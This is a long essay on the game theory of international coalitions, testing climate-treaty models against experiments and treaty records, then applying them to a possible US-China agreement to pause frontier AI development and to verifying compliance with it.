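A range of 100 to 200 is very wide for this game. By the rule given earlier for a threshold that may lie anywhere in a range, coordination should survive a range up to about 16 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the dividing line by varying the range. Groups often avoided the threshold when the range was narrower than the dividing line, and almost always crossed it when the range was wider. This supports the corrected calculation, in which coordination survives slight uncertainty. It also gives a reason to study warning signs, which *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2024) treats as a potential remedy. But a warning that narrows the range should change little if the range stays wider than the dividing line.

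### What this means for trade penalties and tipping

Barrett and Dannenberg recommend trade restrictions and technology standards because both can turn free riding into a coordination problem, as a known threshold does. The experiments support one part of this argument, that people can solve the coordination problem if they can talk. When groups facing a known threshold could make proposals and pledges, 18 of 20 succeeded, compared with 5 of 10 of Tavoni's equal groups, which could not make pledges. The games had different payoffs, so the comparison is rough.

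The first half is harder to support with these games, because the software imposed the loss whatever the players wanted. Countries that use trade penalties have to impose the loss on one another and bear any retaliation. Providing the enforcement can undo its benefit. Dannenberg and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by David McEvoy and others in which coalition members could break their commitments and paid for an outside enforcer. Contrary to theory, paying for enforcement lowered total contributions.

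### From students to governments

These results are better evidence of how people reason than of what governments will do. Some treaty arguments are claims about reasoning, such as Barrett's that nobody would abandon an agreement that is still profitable. In Kosfeld's experiment people sometimes did, but at the average earnings, refusing an organisation of three cost a volunteer less than 20 cents a round. A finance ministry would consider a refusal more carefully if it cost billions.

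Group size matters too. Full participation was common in groups of four and rare in groups of ten, although the rules also differed, and a treaty may need nearly 200 states. Contributions that theory doesn't predict may also shrink with experience. In Burger and Kolstad's experiment, players without a coalition contributed 50% to 70% of their tokens at first and 20% to 30% by the end, so short experiments may overstate how much governments that have negotiated for decades would cooperate.

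Governments also decide through representatives. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) let players elect someone to play the collective-risk game for them. *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) describes the design. Eighteen players formed six "countries" of three and played three games of ten rounds, and voters could replace their representative between games. Players tended to elect selfish representatives, who contributed little and left fairer ones to make up the shortfall. The groups still gained, but the countries with the toughest representatives gained most.

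The representatives were ordinary participants, not diplomats, but real voters are also known to reward hard bargaining. If elections favor hard bargainers, experiments where people play for themselves probably overstate how evenly governments would share the cost. A coalition's voting rule may matter less. *Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012) compared unanimity, a qualified majority and a simple majority for setting a coalition's contributions, and found no significant difference in total welfare.

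## What treaty records show

Researchers can test coalition models against records of which states joined each treaty and when. The models predict that a treaty requiring large cuts beyond what states would make anyway will have few members, and that a treaty with many members will change little. In the models, trade penalties, payments and minimum participation rules can all bring in more members, so the clearest counterexample would be a treaty that nearly every state has joined, that produces large extra cuts and that uses none of these devices.

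### The treaty database

Many large studies draw on the International Environmental Agreements Database, which Ronald Mitchell of the University of Oregon started in 2002. It aims to list every environmental agreement between governments, past and present, and Université Laval has hosted it since 2024. *What We Know (and Could Know) About International Environmental Agreements* (Mitchell, Andonova and colleagues, 2020) puts the total at over 3,000, while *Future-Proofing Environmental Treaties* (Impakter, 2024), reprinted from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, gives about 3,600. More than 1,400 of the agreements are open to three or more parties, according to GEO Mountains' *New Dataset* (2026), which sorts them by relevance to mountain regions.

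These totals overstate the number of separate treaties, because the IEA Database Project's *Definitions* count every amendment as an agreement. The 1954 treaty on oil pollution from ships and its three amendments count as four agreements. The totals also include treaties that never took effect.

For each agreement, the database gives the subject, the parties and usually the text. A separate file in the IEA Database Project's *IEADB Dataset* lists the dates on which each country signed and ratified. Only some agreements have coded information about their design. The database defines environmental agreements without regard to whether they work, so that researchers can study failures as well as successes. It shows which countries joined an agreement, but researchers need other sources to find out what effect joining had.

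### Two obstacles

Suppose ten countries are closing old coal plants and will emit 30% less in ten years with or without a treaty, while ten others will emit as much as they do now. The first ten sign a treaty that requires a 30% cut. Every member complies, and members' emissions fall by 30% while outsiders' stay level, but the treaty caused none of the reduction. Researchers can't observe what the members would have emitted without the treaty, and the members joined because it required no cuts beyond those they were already going to make.

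A common remedy is to compare the change in members' emissions after the treaty with the change in outsiders' emissions over the same period. This difference-in-differences method removes lasting differences between the two groups, but its estimate of the treaty's effect would still include the coal closures if they began when the treaty did.

Leakage causes a further error. If a treaty leads members to cut emissions by 7% and outsiders to raise theirs by 1%, comparing the two groups gives an effect of 8%. This overstates what the treaty achieved, because the outsiders' increase offset part of the members' cut.

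### Do demanding treaties have fewer members?

Researchers can't observe the extra cuts a treaty requires, so they usually score its text for features such as binding obligations, precise targets and monitoring. *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms* scored more than 200 global environmental treaties concluded since 1950. More specific obligations had a small, statistically insignificant negative effect on ratification, and monitoring and enforcement provisions had no significant effect.

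Other researchers disagree about how obligations affect participation. *The Participation Dilemma*, a survey of this literature by Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa (2022), describes a study of 200 agreements in which tighter obligations reduced participation. Gabriele Spilker and Vally Koubi found the same in a study of 220 treaties and 162 countries. Some of these studies share data, so part of the disagreement probably comes from how researchers score treaties.

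The scores also don't reliably measure how demanding a treaty is in the theory's sense. A binding 30% target scores highly even if every member would have cut 40% on its own. Negotiators also weaken targets until enough states will sign, so the treaties that would have driven most countries away may never have been written. If the trade-off between ambition and membership is strong, negotiators have more reason to avoid such treaties, and the database will contain few examples of the trade-off.

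The evidence on treaty rules is more consistent with the models. Spilker and Koubi found that countries were more likely to ratify treaties that offered money or technical help to developing countries. Justin Leinaweaver's study of 55 agreements found more ratifications where a treaty set precise targets and required a minimum number of members before taking effect. But negotiators may set a high minimum because they already expect many countries to join, which could partly explain the link between minimums and ratifications.

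### Acid rain in Europe

Sulphur dioxide drifts across borders and falls as acid rain. Members of the 1985 Helsinki Protocol agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by at least 30% from the 1980 level by 1993. Nearly all complied, which could mean either that the treaty worked or that its target was easy to meet.

Murdoch, Sandler and Vijverberg (2003), in *The participation decision versus the level of participation in an environmental treaty*, modelled Helsinki as a two-stage game like the participation game, to separate what led countries to join from what determined how much they cut. They used a spatial probit, a statistical model of a yes-or-no choice in which one country's decision can depend on its neighbours'. According to Bellelli and colleagues' summary, the cost of cutting emissions was important in explaining who joined. Comparing members with outsiders would therefore overstate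 what Helsinki achieved.

Studies disagree on whether these treaties reduced emissions. Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova accounted for countries choosing whether to ratify, and found that the Helsinki Protocol had no significant effect on sulphur emissions. Espen Bratberg, Sigve Tjøtta and Torgeir Øines found that the 1988 Sofia Protocol on nitrogen oxides led its members to cut emissions more than they would have without it.

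Finus and Tjotta (2003), in *The Oslo protocol on sulfur reduction*, compared the targets of the second sulphur treaty, signed in 1994, with their calculations of how much countries would cut if each acted alone and how much would be best for all of them together. They concluded that Oslo was "not the great leap forward". Testing the theory requires this comparison, but the comparison depends on estimates of what sulphur damage costs each country, and a government may have valued the damage differently.

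### Kyoto

Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in 2012 that countries with Kyoto targets emitted about 7% less at home than they would have otherwise. Their carbon footprints, which count the emissions from making everything a country consumes, did not change, because imports carried more carbon. In 2017 Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler compared major emitters with targets to weighted averages of countries without them, chosen to match each emitter's earlier record. They found very little evidence that the targets had reduced emissions.

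The Kyoto Protocol fits the prediction that a broad treaty changes little. Nearly every state ratified it, but fewer than 40 countries had emissions targets, and estimates of the cuts those targets produced range from almost nothing to a few per cent.

The leakage estimates are less reliable than they look. Aichele and Felbermayr also found, in 2013, that Kyoto reduced the exports of countries with targets by about 10%. Bellelli and colleagues suspect that this is too high, because the study covered 1999 to 2007, when much industry moved to developing countries. China's exports grew from $250 billion in 2001 to $1,250 billion in 2007. Another study in the survey finds a break in G20 trade in 2003, two years before Kyoto took effect. China's entry into the World Trade Organization at the end of 2001 could explain that break as easily as the treaty could.

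### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol has 198 parties, including every UN member state, and they have stopped almost all production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals it was written to control. It is therefore the strongest apparent counterexample to the claim that effective treaties stay small.

In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths over more than a century, at a cost of about $21 billion. If the United States made the same cuts alone, it would still gain about $1.4 trillion. These estimates support Barrett's argument that a large industrial country would have banned ozone-depleting chemicals on its own. But they also imply that other countries' cuts were worth about $2.2 trillion to the United States, so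 the gain from cooperation was small only if most of those countries would also have acted alone.

Murdoch and Sandler argued that countries would have cut CFC emissions even without the Montreal Protocol. In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (1997), they studied cuts made in the late 1980s, before the treaty could have forced them. If each country contributes to a public good only as much as serves its own interest, richer countries should contribute more. An earlier working paper by the two, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, reported that national income and two measures of countries' preferences explained most of the variation in cuts. They concluded that the cuts were consistent with governments acting alone.

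The data behind this result are disputed. Wagner (2009), in an article also called *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, showed that most of the emissions figures were estimated instead of measured, and that they implied larger cuts than countries reported to the UN Environment Programme. The estimation method may have produced the link between income and cuts. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that their data were the right ones because policymakers were responding to the information available at the time. That is a reasonable defence of a study of governments' motives, but it doesn't show that the cuts took place.

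The result would be ambiguous even with perfect data, since rich countries would probably cut more under a cooperative agreement too. Behaviour before a treaty also differs from behaviour without one. In *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003) found evidence that producers raised output before the negotiations because a higher starting level would make the required cuts easier. They could only model the United States against the rest of the world, but estimated a net increase in world production.

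Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, projected CFC emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the Montreal Protocol had a real effect. The dispute over its effect mainly concerns the first targets, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Governments agreed in 1990 to stop using CFCs altogether by 2000, and evidence about the late 1980s can't show whether they would have done that without a treaty.

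### Trade measures or payments?

The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in CFCs with countries outside it. Eric Neumayer studied six treaties and 175 countries and found that a country's imports and exports predicted ratification only for the Montreal Protocol and two other treaties that restrict trade. Of these three, only Montreal tests the effect of trade penalties, because the other two, which cover endangered species and hazardous chemicals, were written to regulate trade. Countries that trade more have a direct interest in them, whether or not outsiders are penalized.

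The timing of ratifications provides better evidence. Wagner's *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation* (2016) models governments deciding in each period whether to join, with the net benefit of membership rising over time. If free riding dominates, one country's ratification should delay the others'. For the Montreal Protocol, Wagner found instead that countries encouraged one another to join, which shortened the time to ratification by 12%, or 208 days, on average. Economic dependence and trade contributed most, ahead of reputation and fairness.

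This contradicts the basic model, in which a country gains less by joining as membership grows, and fits the models with tariffs, in which it gains more. But ratifying seven months earlier is a modest effect in a process that took about five years. It doesn't show that countries would have stayed out for good without the trade restrictions.

Payments probably helped persuade some of the largest developing countries to join. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to cover poorer countries' costs, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Restrictions on trade with outsiders were tightening in the same years, so the dates alone aren't enough to separate the two causes. Either way, Montreal is a counterexample to the basic model but is consistent with models in which trade penalties and payments can hold a large agreement together.

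### What predicts ratification

The largest ratification dataset, from *An empirical analysis of participation in international environmental agreements* (Bellelli, Scarpa and Aftab, 2023), covers 258 agreements. It corrects an error in earlier work by identifying which countries could join each one. Without that correction, a landlocked African state counts as having refused a treaty on the Baltic Sea, and regional treaties look much less popular than they are.

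With the correction, regional agreements attract ratification far more often than global ones. Bellelli and colleagues recommend building cooperation from smaller, connected regional treaties. But the pessimistic model also predicts this finding. A stable coalition of three is 60% of a five-country region and 3% of a hundred-country world, so higher ratification rates don't necessarily mean that regional treaties overcome free riding.

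A country is also more likely to ratify a treaty if its neighbours do, by as much as 80% if all of them ratify. Some of this may come from shared circumstances, since neighbours often have the same polluted rivers and negotiators. Countries can also easily follow one another into a treaty that requires little of them.

Ratification also varies with domestic politics. More environmental lobbying is associated with more ratification, while industrial lobbying has no significant effect. Bellelli and colleagues suggest that industry prefers to contest how governments carry out a treaty. If so, ratification records miss most of its influence. The survey also cites a study of 41 global agreements, in which developing countries tended to ratify shortly before elections and rich countries soon after them. A model that gives each country a single fixed payoff can't explain that timing.

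### Which predictions survive

The idea that payments increase membership is well supported, and the idea that minimum participation rules do so is less well supported. The prediction that broad treaties add little fits Kyoto, but the evidence on Montreal remains disputed. The prediction that each ratification discourages others has the least support, at least for ratification itself.

Researchers have hardly tested the small-coalition paradox directly. A direct test would need estimates of the gain from cooperation for many treaties, including failed ones, and such estimates exist for only a handful. The dispute over how the remaining members respond when a country leaves is equally unresolved. The description of the database's membership file lists signature, ratification and entry into force but not withdrawals, so a researcher would have to collect data on withdrawals separately and then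 check whether the other members weakened their policies.

Recent work with the database has mostly described trends. Summaries in the IEA Database Project's *Research notes* from 2025 report that governments have been making fewer environmental treaties for more than a decade. This could mean that the easy agreements came first and free riding now blocks the rest, or that existing treaties already cover most subjects. In fisheries, the number of amendments per agreement fell by 92% between the 1950s and the 2010s, while decisions by the treaties' governing bodies rose by 42%. Members usually don't ratify these decisions individually, so a treaty can become more demanding without a change in the ratification record.

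## What the models predict for an agreement on frontier AI

No treaty limits the development of frontier AI, so there is no record of states joining or leaving one. By late 2026, there were talks between the United States and China, a few formal models of AI races and several proposals for a coalition.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, had led a first exchange earlier that month. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House expected the next one "by November 2026" and China's State Council "in November 2026". The Taiwanese news site UDN reported the date as 27 November in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

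On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the meeting included this (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

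None of these terms commits either government to slow development. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead, and in the same week the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology.

Treaty models predict that agreements like this are easy to reach, because a government that gives up almost nothing by joining gains almost nothing by leaving. A promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions could require a bigger sacrifice in a war, when a faster automated system might give one side an advantage. Neither side has said how the other could check that it was keeping the promise.

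### How many states matter

The number of states that can build a frontier system largely determines how many would need to restrain themselves. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Edward Roussel and colleagues model only two states because so few places have the necessary computing power and talent, but they expect that more states might gain the capacity later.

Bessent described the chip gap between the United States and China as large. The best American AI chip that China can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and he thought China was "probably many years behind" in making its own. The gap between the two countries' AI systems could be much smaller, since a laboratory with fewer chips can learn from work done elsewhere. Li Gan's model in *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries.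 The six-month lag comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that puts it at four to eight months. Gan uses these figures as illustrations, not measurements of either country.

Openly published models could increase the number of states that an agreement needs to include. A state that can't train a frontier system can still adapt a published one, so more states could come close to the frontier as the lag between open models and the best closed ones shrinks. An agreement between two governments might then cover every leading laboratory but leave out several states whose restraint matters.

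### When would two states both pause?

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, each state either races towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work, or pauses to make development as safe as possible. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and its rival gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe reduces each state's payoff by *C*. The chance of catastrophe is zero if the winner paused and 15% if it raced, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

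Racing also makes a state more likely to win. If two states are equally advanced and there is fairly little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, a state that races while its rival pauses wins 82% of the time. The table shows the payoffs calculated from the model's formulas, assuming the loser gets nothing.

| Harm from catastrophe (*C*) | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Both race | Pause while the rival races |
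|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

In the first row, each state races whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. In the second, each does what it expects the other to do. In the third, each pauses whatever the other does.

A state prefers to pause alongside a paused rival when

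$$C \ge \frac{W}{r}\left(1-e^{-r/\sigma}\right)p - 1,$$

where *r* is the 15% risk, σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence (0.1 in the table) and *p* is the rival's chance of winning if both pause. For equal rivals the threshold is about 1.6, so a mutual pause is stable if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. From about 8.9, a state would pause even if its rival raced.

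The lower threshold falls to 0.8 if *W* is 0.7, because losing is then less bad. It rises to 2.9 if racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15%. It also rises to 2.9 for a state so far behind that it has only a 25% chance of winning when both pause, since racing is its best hope of catching up. The threshold for the leading state is then only 0.3, so it may want to pause while its rival races on.

These thresholds depend on the model's definition of a pause. Two paused states still compete, each with an even chance of winning safely, so a mutual pause is worth 0.5 to each. If a pause meant that nobody built superintelligence, it would be worth zero. A state that raced alone would be certain to win but would run a 15% risk of catastrophe, so the mutual pause would be stable only if *C* were at least 5.7. The model therefore supports slower, safer development more strongly than a halt.

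Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging. They cite opinion polls, open letters from researchers and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but the threshold depends on how a government weighs a catastrophe against winning. Trump's remark in Shenzhen that the technology is "almost completely good" suggests that his administration weighs the two very differently from the researchers.

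### How long would a pause hold?

In Roussel's model, two states choose once and keep to their choices. Gan models what happens if one cheats in secret. Two countries agree to pause and pay for inspections, and then each decides whether to comply. In his main example, each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances without being stopped gets 3.2, and the country still pausing gets 0.6. If inspectors find the secret project in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0.

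A country can't expect to gain by cheating if the chance of detection in time is at least 32%. Its expected payoff from cheating, based on 3.2 if it isn't detected in time and 1.0 if it is, is then no more than the 2.5 it gets by complying. The inspections needed for that chance of detection must also cost little enough that both countries still prefer the agreement to a race. With Gan's costs, both conditions hold only if the victim has at least 6.9 months to respond.

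At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader. As computing power grows, that time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. It reaches 6.9 months at month 18.9, and from then on the inspections needed to deter cheating cost more than the agreement is worth to either country.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
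|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting development takes one month | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |

Halving the cost of inspections is enough for Gan's three-year pause, because after month 31.8 a secret project would not have time to catch up before the pause ended. Plan A's pause lasts five years, and if catch-up time kept falling at the same pace, cooperation would fail after about three years even with the cheaper inspections. In Gan's example, hardware guarantees, which would let AI chips prove that their owners were following agreed rules, would help most by making inspections cheaper.

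The incident channel could also help if it shortened the time a government took to respond. Its value is limited, though, because a government that was cheating wouldn't use it to report itself.

Gan's result depends on assuming that a country gains a decisive advantage by overtaking its rival during the pause. In his calibration, a follower that overtook the paused leader would still finish second, because the leader would restart on schedule and reach the final stage first, at month 39.6. The agreement is therefore less fragile if a lead of a few months brings no lasting power.

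The two models differ on whether an agreement is easier between equals. In Roussel's formulas, the mutual pause is stable at the lowest *C* when the two states are equal, since neither is desperate to catch up. In Gan's, equality leaves less time to respond. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and were still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and cooperation would never hold at Gan's baseline cost. The results differ because Roussel's model leaves out secrecy.

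They also disagree about the effect of danger. In Roussel's model, a worse catastrophe always makes pausing more attractive. Gan also ran his model with the risks from the scenario behind his calibration, where an immediate race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At that level of risk, a country that discovered cheating would do better to keep waiting than to join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible and inspections do not deter cheating. Cooperation becomes possible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and it ends at month 10.4. Barrett's objection to punishments that hurt those who carry them out applies here, because joining the race could itself cause the catastrophe.

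### From two capable states to six

These models have only two players, so they can show whether a pause would hold but not how many states would join. Roussel and colleagues leave larger numbers of states to future work, though they expect more players to make a moratorium harder. The participation game used for climate treaties can give a rough estimate of how many would join, using the version in which each state either acts or doesn't. The stable coalition size in that version is the cost ratio rounded up.

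Suppose, for illustration, that each capable state's restraint gives every capable state, including itself, a benefit of 1, and that the restraining state loses 1.5. The stable agreement has two members, since each member of a pair gains 2 and loses 1.5, while a state that restrained alone would lose 0.5 overall. If only two states can build frontier systems, both restrain and the agreement includes every capable state. If six can, the other four keep racing, and the six together get a third of the gain they would get from full restraint.

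The table shows how the result changes with the cost ratio.

| Cost ratio | Two capable states | Three capable states | Six capable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Both stop without an agreement | All stop without an agreement | All stop without an agreement |
| 1.5 | 2 join | 2 join | 2 join |
| 2.5 | None | 3 join | 3 join |
| 4.5 | None | None | 5 join |

With only two capable states, there are no free riders, but each state gets only one other state's restraint in return for its own. If the cost ratio is above 2, neither gains even if both comply. A government that sees its lead in AI as essential to national security probably has a high cost ratio, so having only two players doesn't guarantee an agreement.

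Outsiders can also undo part of what members do, for example by hiring their engineers or attracting investment that would have gone to them. Suppose that four outsiders together undo 30% of each restraint, in equal shares. Each member of a pair would then get 1.4 for a cost of 1.5, so the pair does nothing. With a third member, only three outsiders remain, and each member gets 2.3 for the same cost. Three is the stable size, because a fourth state would get 1.9 after costs by joining and 2.3 by staying out.

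In the earlier climate example with rising costs, leakage made the agreement smaller. With frontier AI, leakage works like a higher cost ratio, which makes each member more necessary to the others. If only two states are capable, however, no third state can join to offset the leakage. If laboratories could undo 30% of the pair's restraint by moving to countries without their own frontier industry, the agreement would fail.

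The positions in the wider debate lead to different predictions for the six states, because each relies on a different assumption about AI.

| Position | Assumption about AI | Prediction for six capable states |
|---|---|---|
| Effective agreements stay small | Each restraint adds a little safety, and the rest carry on if one state leaves | Two join and secure 33% of the gain |
| All states can stay in | If one state leaves, the rest go back to racing | All six join |
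| Treaty rules can bring states in | Members share technology worth at least 0.5 to each and can keep it from outsiders | All six join |
| Outsiders gain power over members | Each outsider takes 1 from each member | Four join and secure 67% of the gain |
| Restraint is a weakest-link good | Nobody is safer until all six stop | All six join, or none |

The second assumption is easier to defend for AI than for climate treaties if an outsider can gain power over the others. In this example, if one outsider could take more than 3.5 from each of the other five, those five would resume racing out of self-interest, so nobody would leave the agreement. That again depends on the response time in Gan's model.

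### A coalition led by the United States and China

The draft treaty on superintelligence that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2025 starts with the United States and China. If they are the only capable states and the cost ratio is 1.5, both the pessimistic and optimistic theories predict that neither will leave. If either did, the other would lose by restraining itself alone, so it would abandon restraint too. The main threats are then secret cheating and a government that values its lead too highly to join.

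If six states are capable, the United States and China have to deal with four others. The draft treaty provides for coercing them if necessary, but paying them looks cheap, since each of the four needs only 0.5 to restrain itself. The United States and China could split the total cost of 2, and each would end up with 3.5 instead of 0.5. But if either country left the agreement, the other would still gain by paying all four itself. The one that left would get 4 without paying, so each would prefer the other to pay.

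Shared technology avoids this problem because a state that leaves the agreement loses the technology. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager have studied a bargain for AI like the one in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, where states that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear technology. In the six-state example, shared technology worth 0.5 to each member would be enough to keep all six in the agreement.

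Technology valuable enough to attract a rival may also help it cheat. In Gan's example, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed, and cooperation ends at month 18.9. If it ran at 27% and the follower were still six months behind, cooperation would end at month 8. Civilian products and medical applications would be safer to share than chips. Chips may also be losing their appeal as a reward, since Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it built up its own industry.

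The United States has so far used chip controls to stay ahead of China. A coalition that included both could use the same controls on third states, reducing the number able to race. This would make the small-coalition result less of a problem without the coalition having to persuade more states to join. It would work as long as the coalition controlled the supply of advanced chips and other states couldn't reach the frontier with fewer of them.

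Domestic politics could upset any of these predictions. In late November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, the opposite of Trump's position. An American government that took her view would have a much lower cost ratio, even with the same technology and the same Chinese policy. Its successor might leave the agreement, so a Chinese government deciding whether to join would have to consider the next American election as well as the current president.

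### Starting with the middle powers

Other proposals would have middle powers, states with large economies but no superpower status, start an agreement without waiting for the United States and China. If these states can't build frontier systems, the small-coalition models predict that their agreement will be easy to form but achieve little at first, because they would be agreeing not to build systems they weren't about to build.

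The agreement could matter later. Suppose that four middle powers have no frontier laboratories yet, so each gives up only 0.5 by promising never to build one. If each promise will eventually bring every state 1, they gain by signing even if nobody else does. Once they are capable, keeping the promise means giving up 1.5, and each would gain 0.5 by leaving. If the promises held anyway, the United States and China would remain the only capable states, and an agreement between them would cover every capable state. The case for starting early depends on capability spreading to the middle powers and on the treaty still binding them afterward, which would require inspections to begin before they had much to hide.

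Middle powers could also put pressure on the two leaders through trade. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model with retaliation, the United States would join only if the founders mattered considerably more to its trade than all the countries still outside, including China. A few middle powers are unlikely to matter that much. They would have a better chance if they controlled something the laboratories couldn't easily buy elsewhere, such as specialised chipmaking equipment.

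If restraint is a weakest-link good, a middle-power agreement brings no safety until both leaders, the United States and China, join. A clause that brought the treaty into force only after both had ratified it would make it safe for the founders to sign early, but it would also give each leader the kind of bargaining power that Russia had over the Kyoto Protocol.
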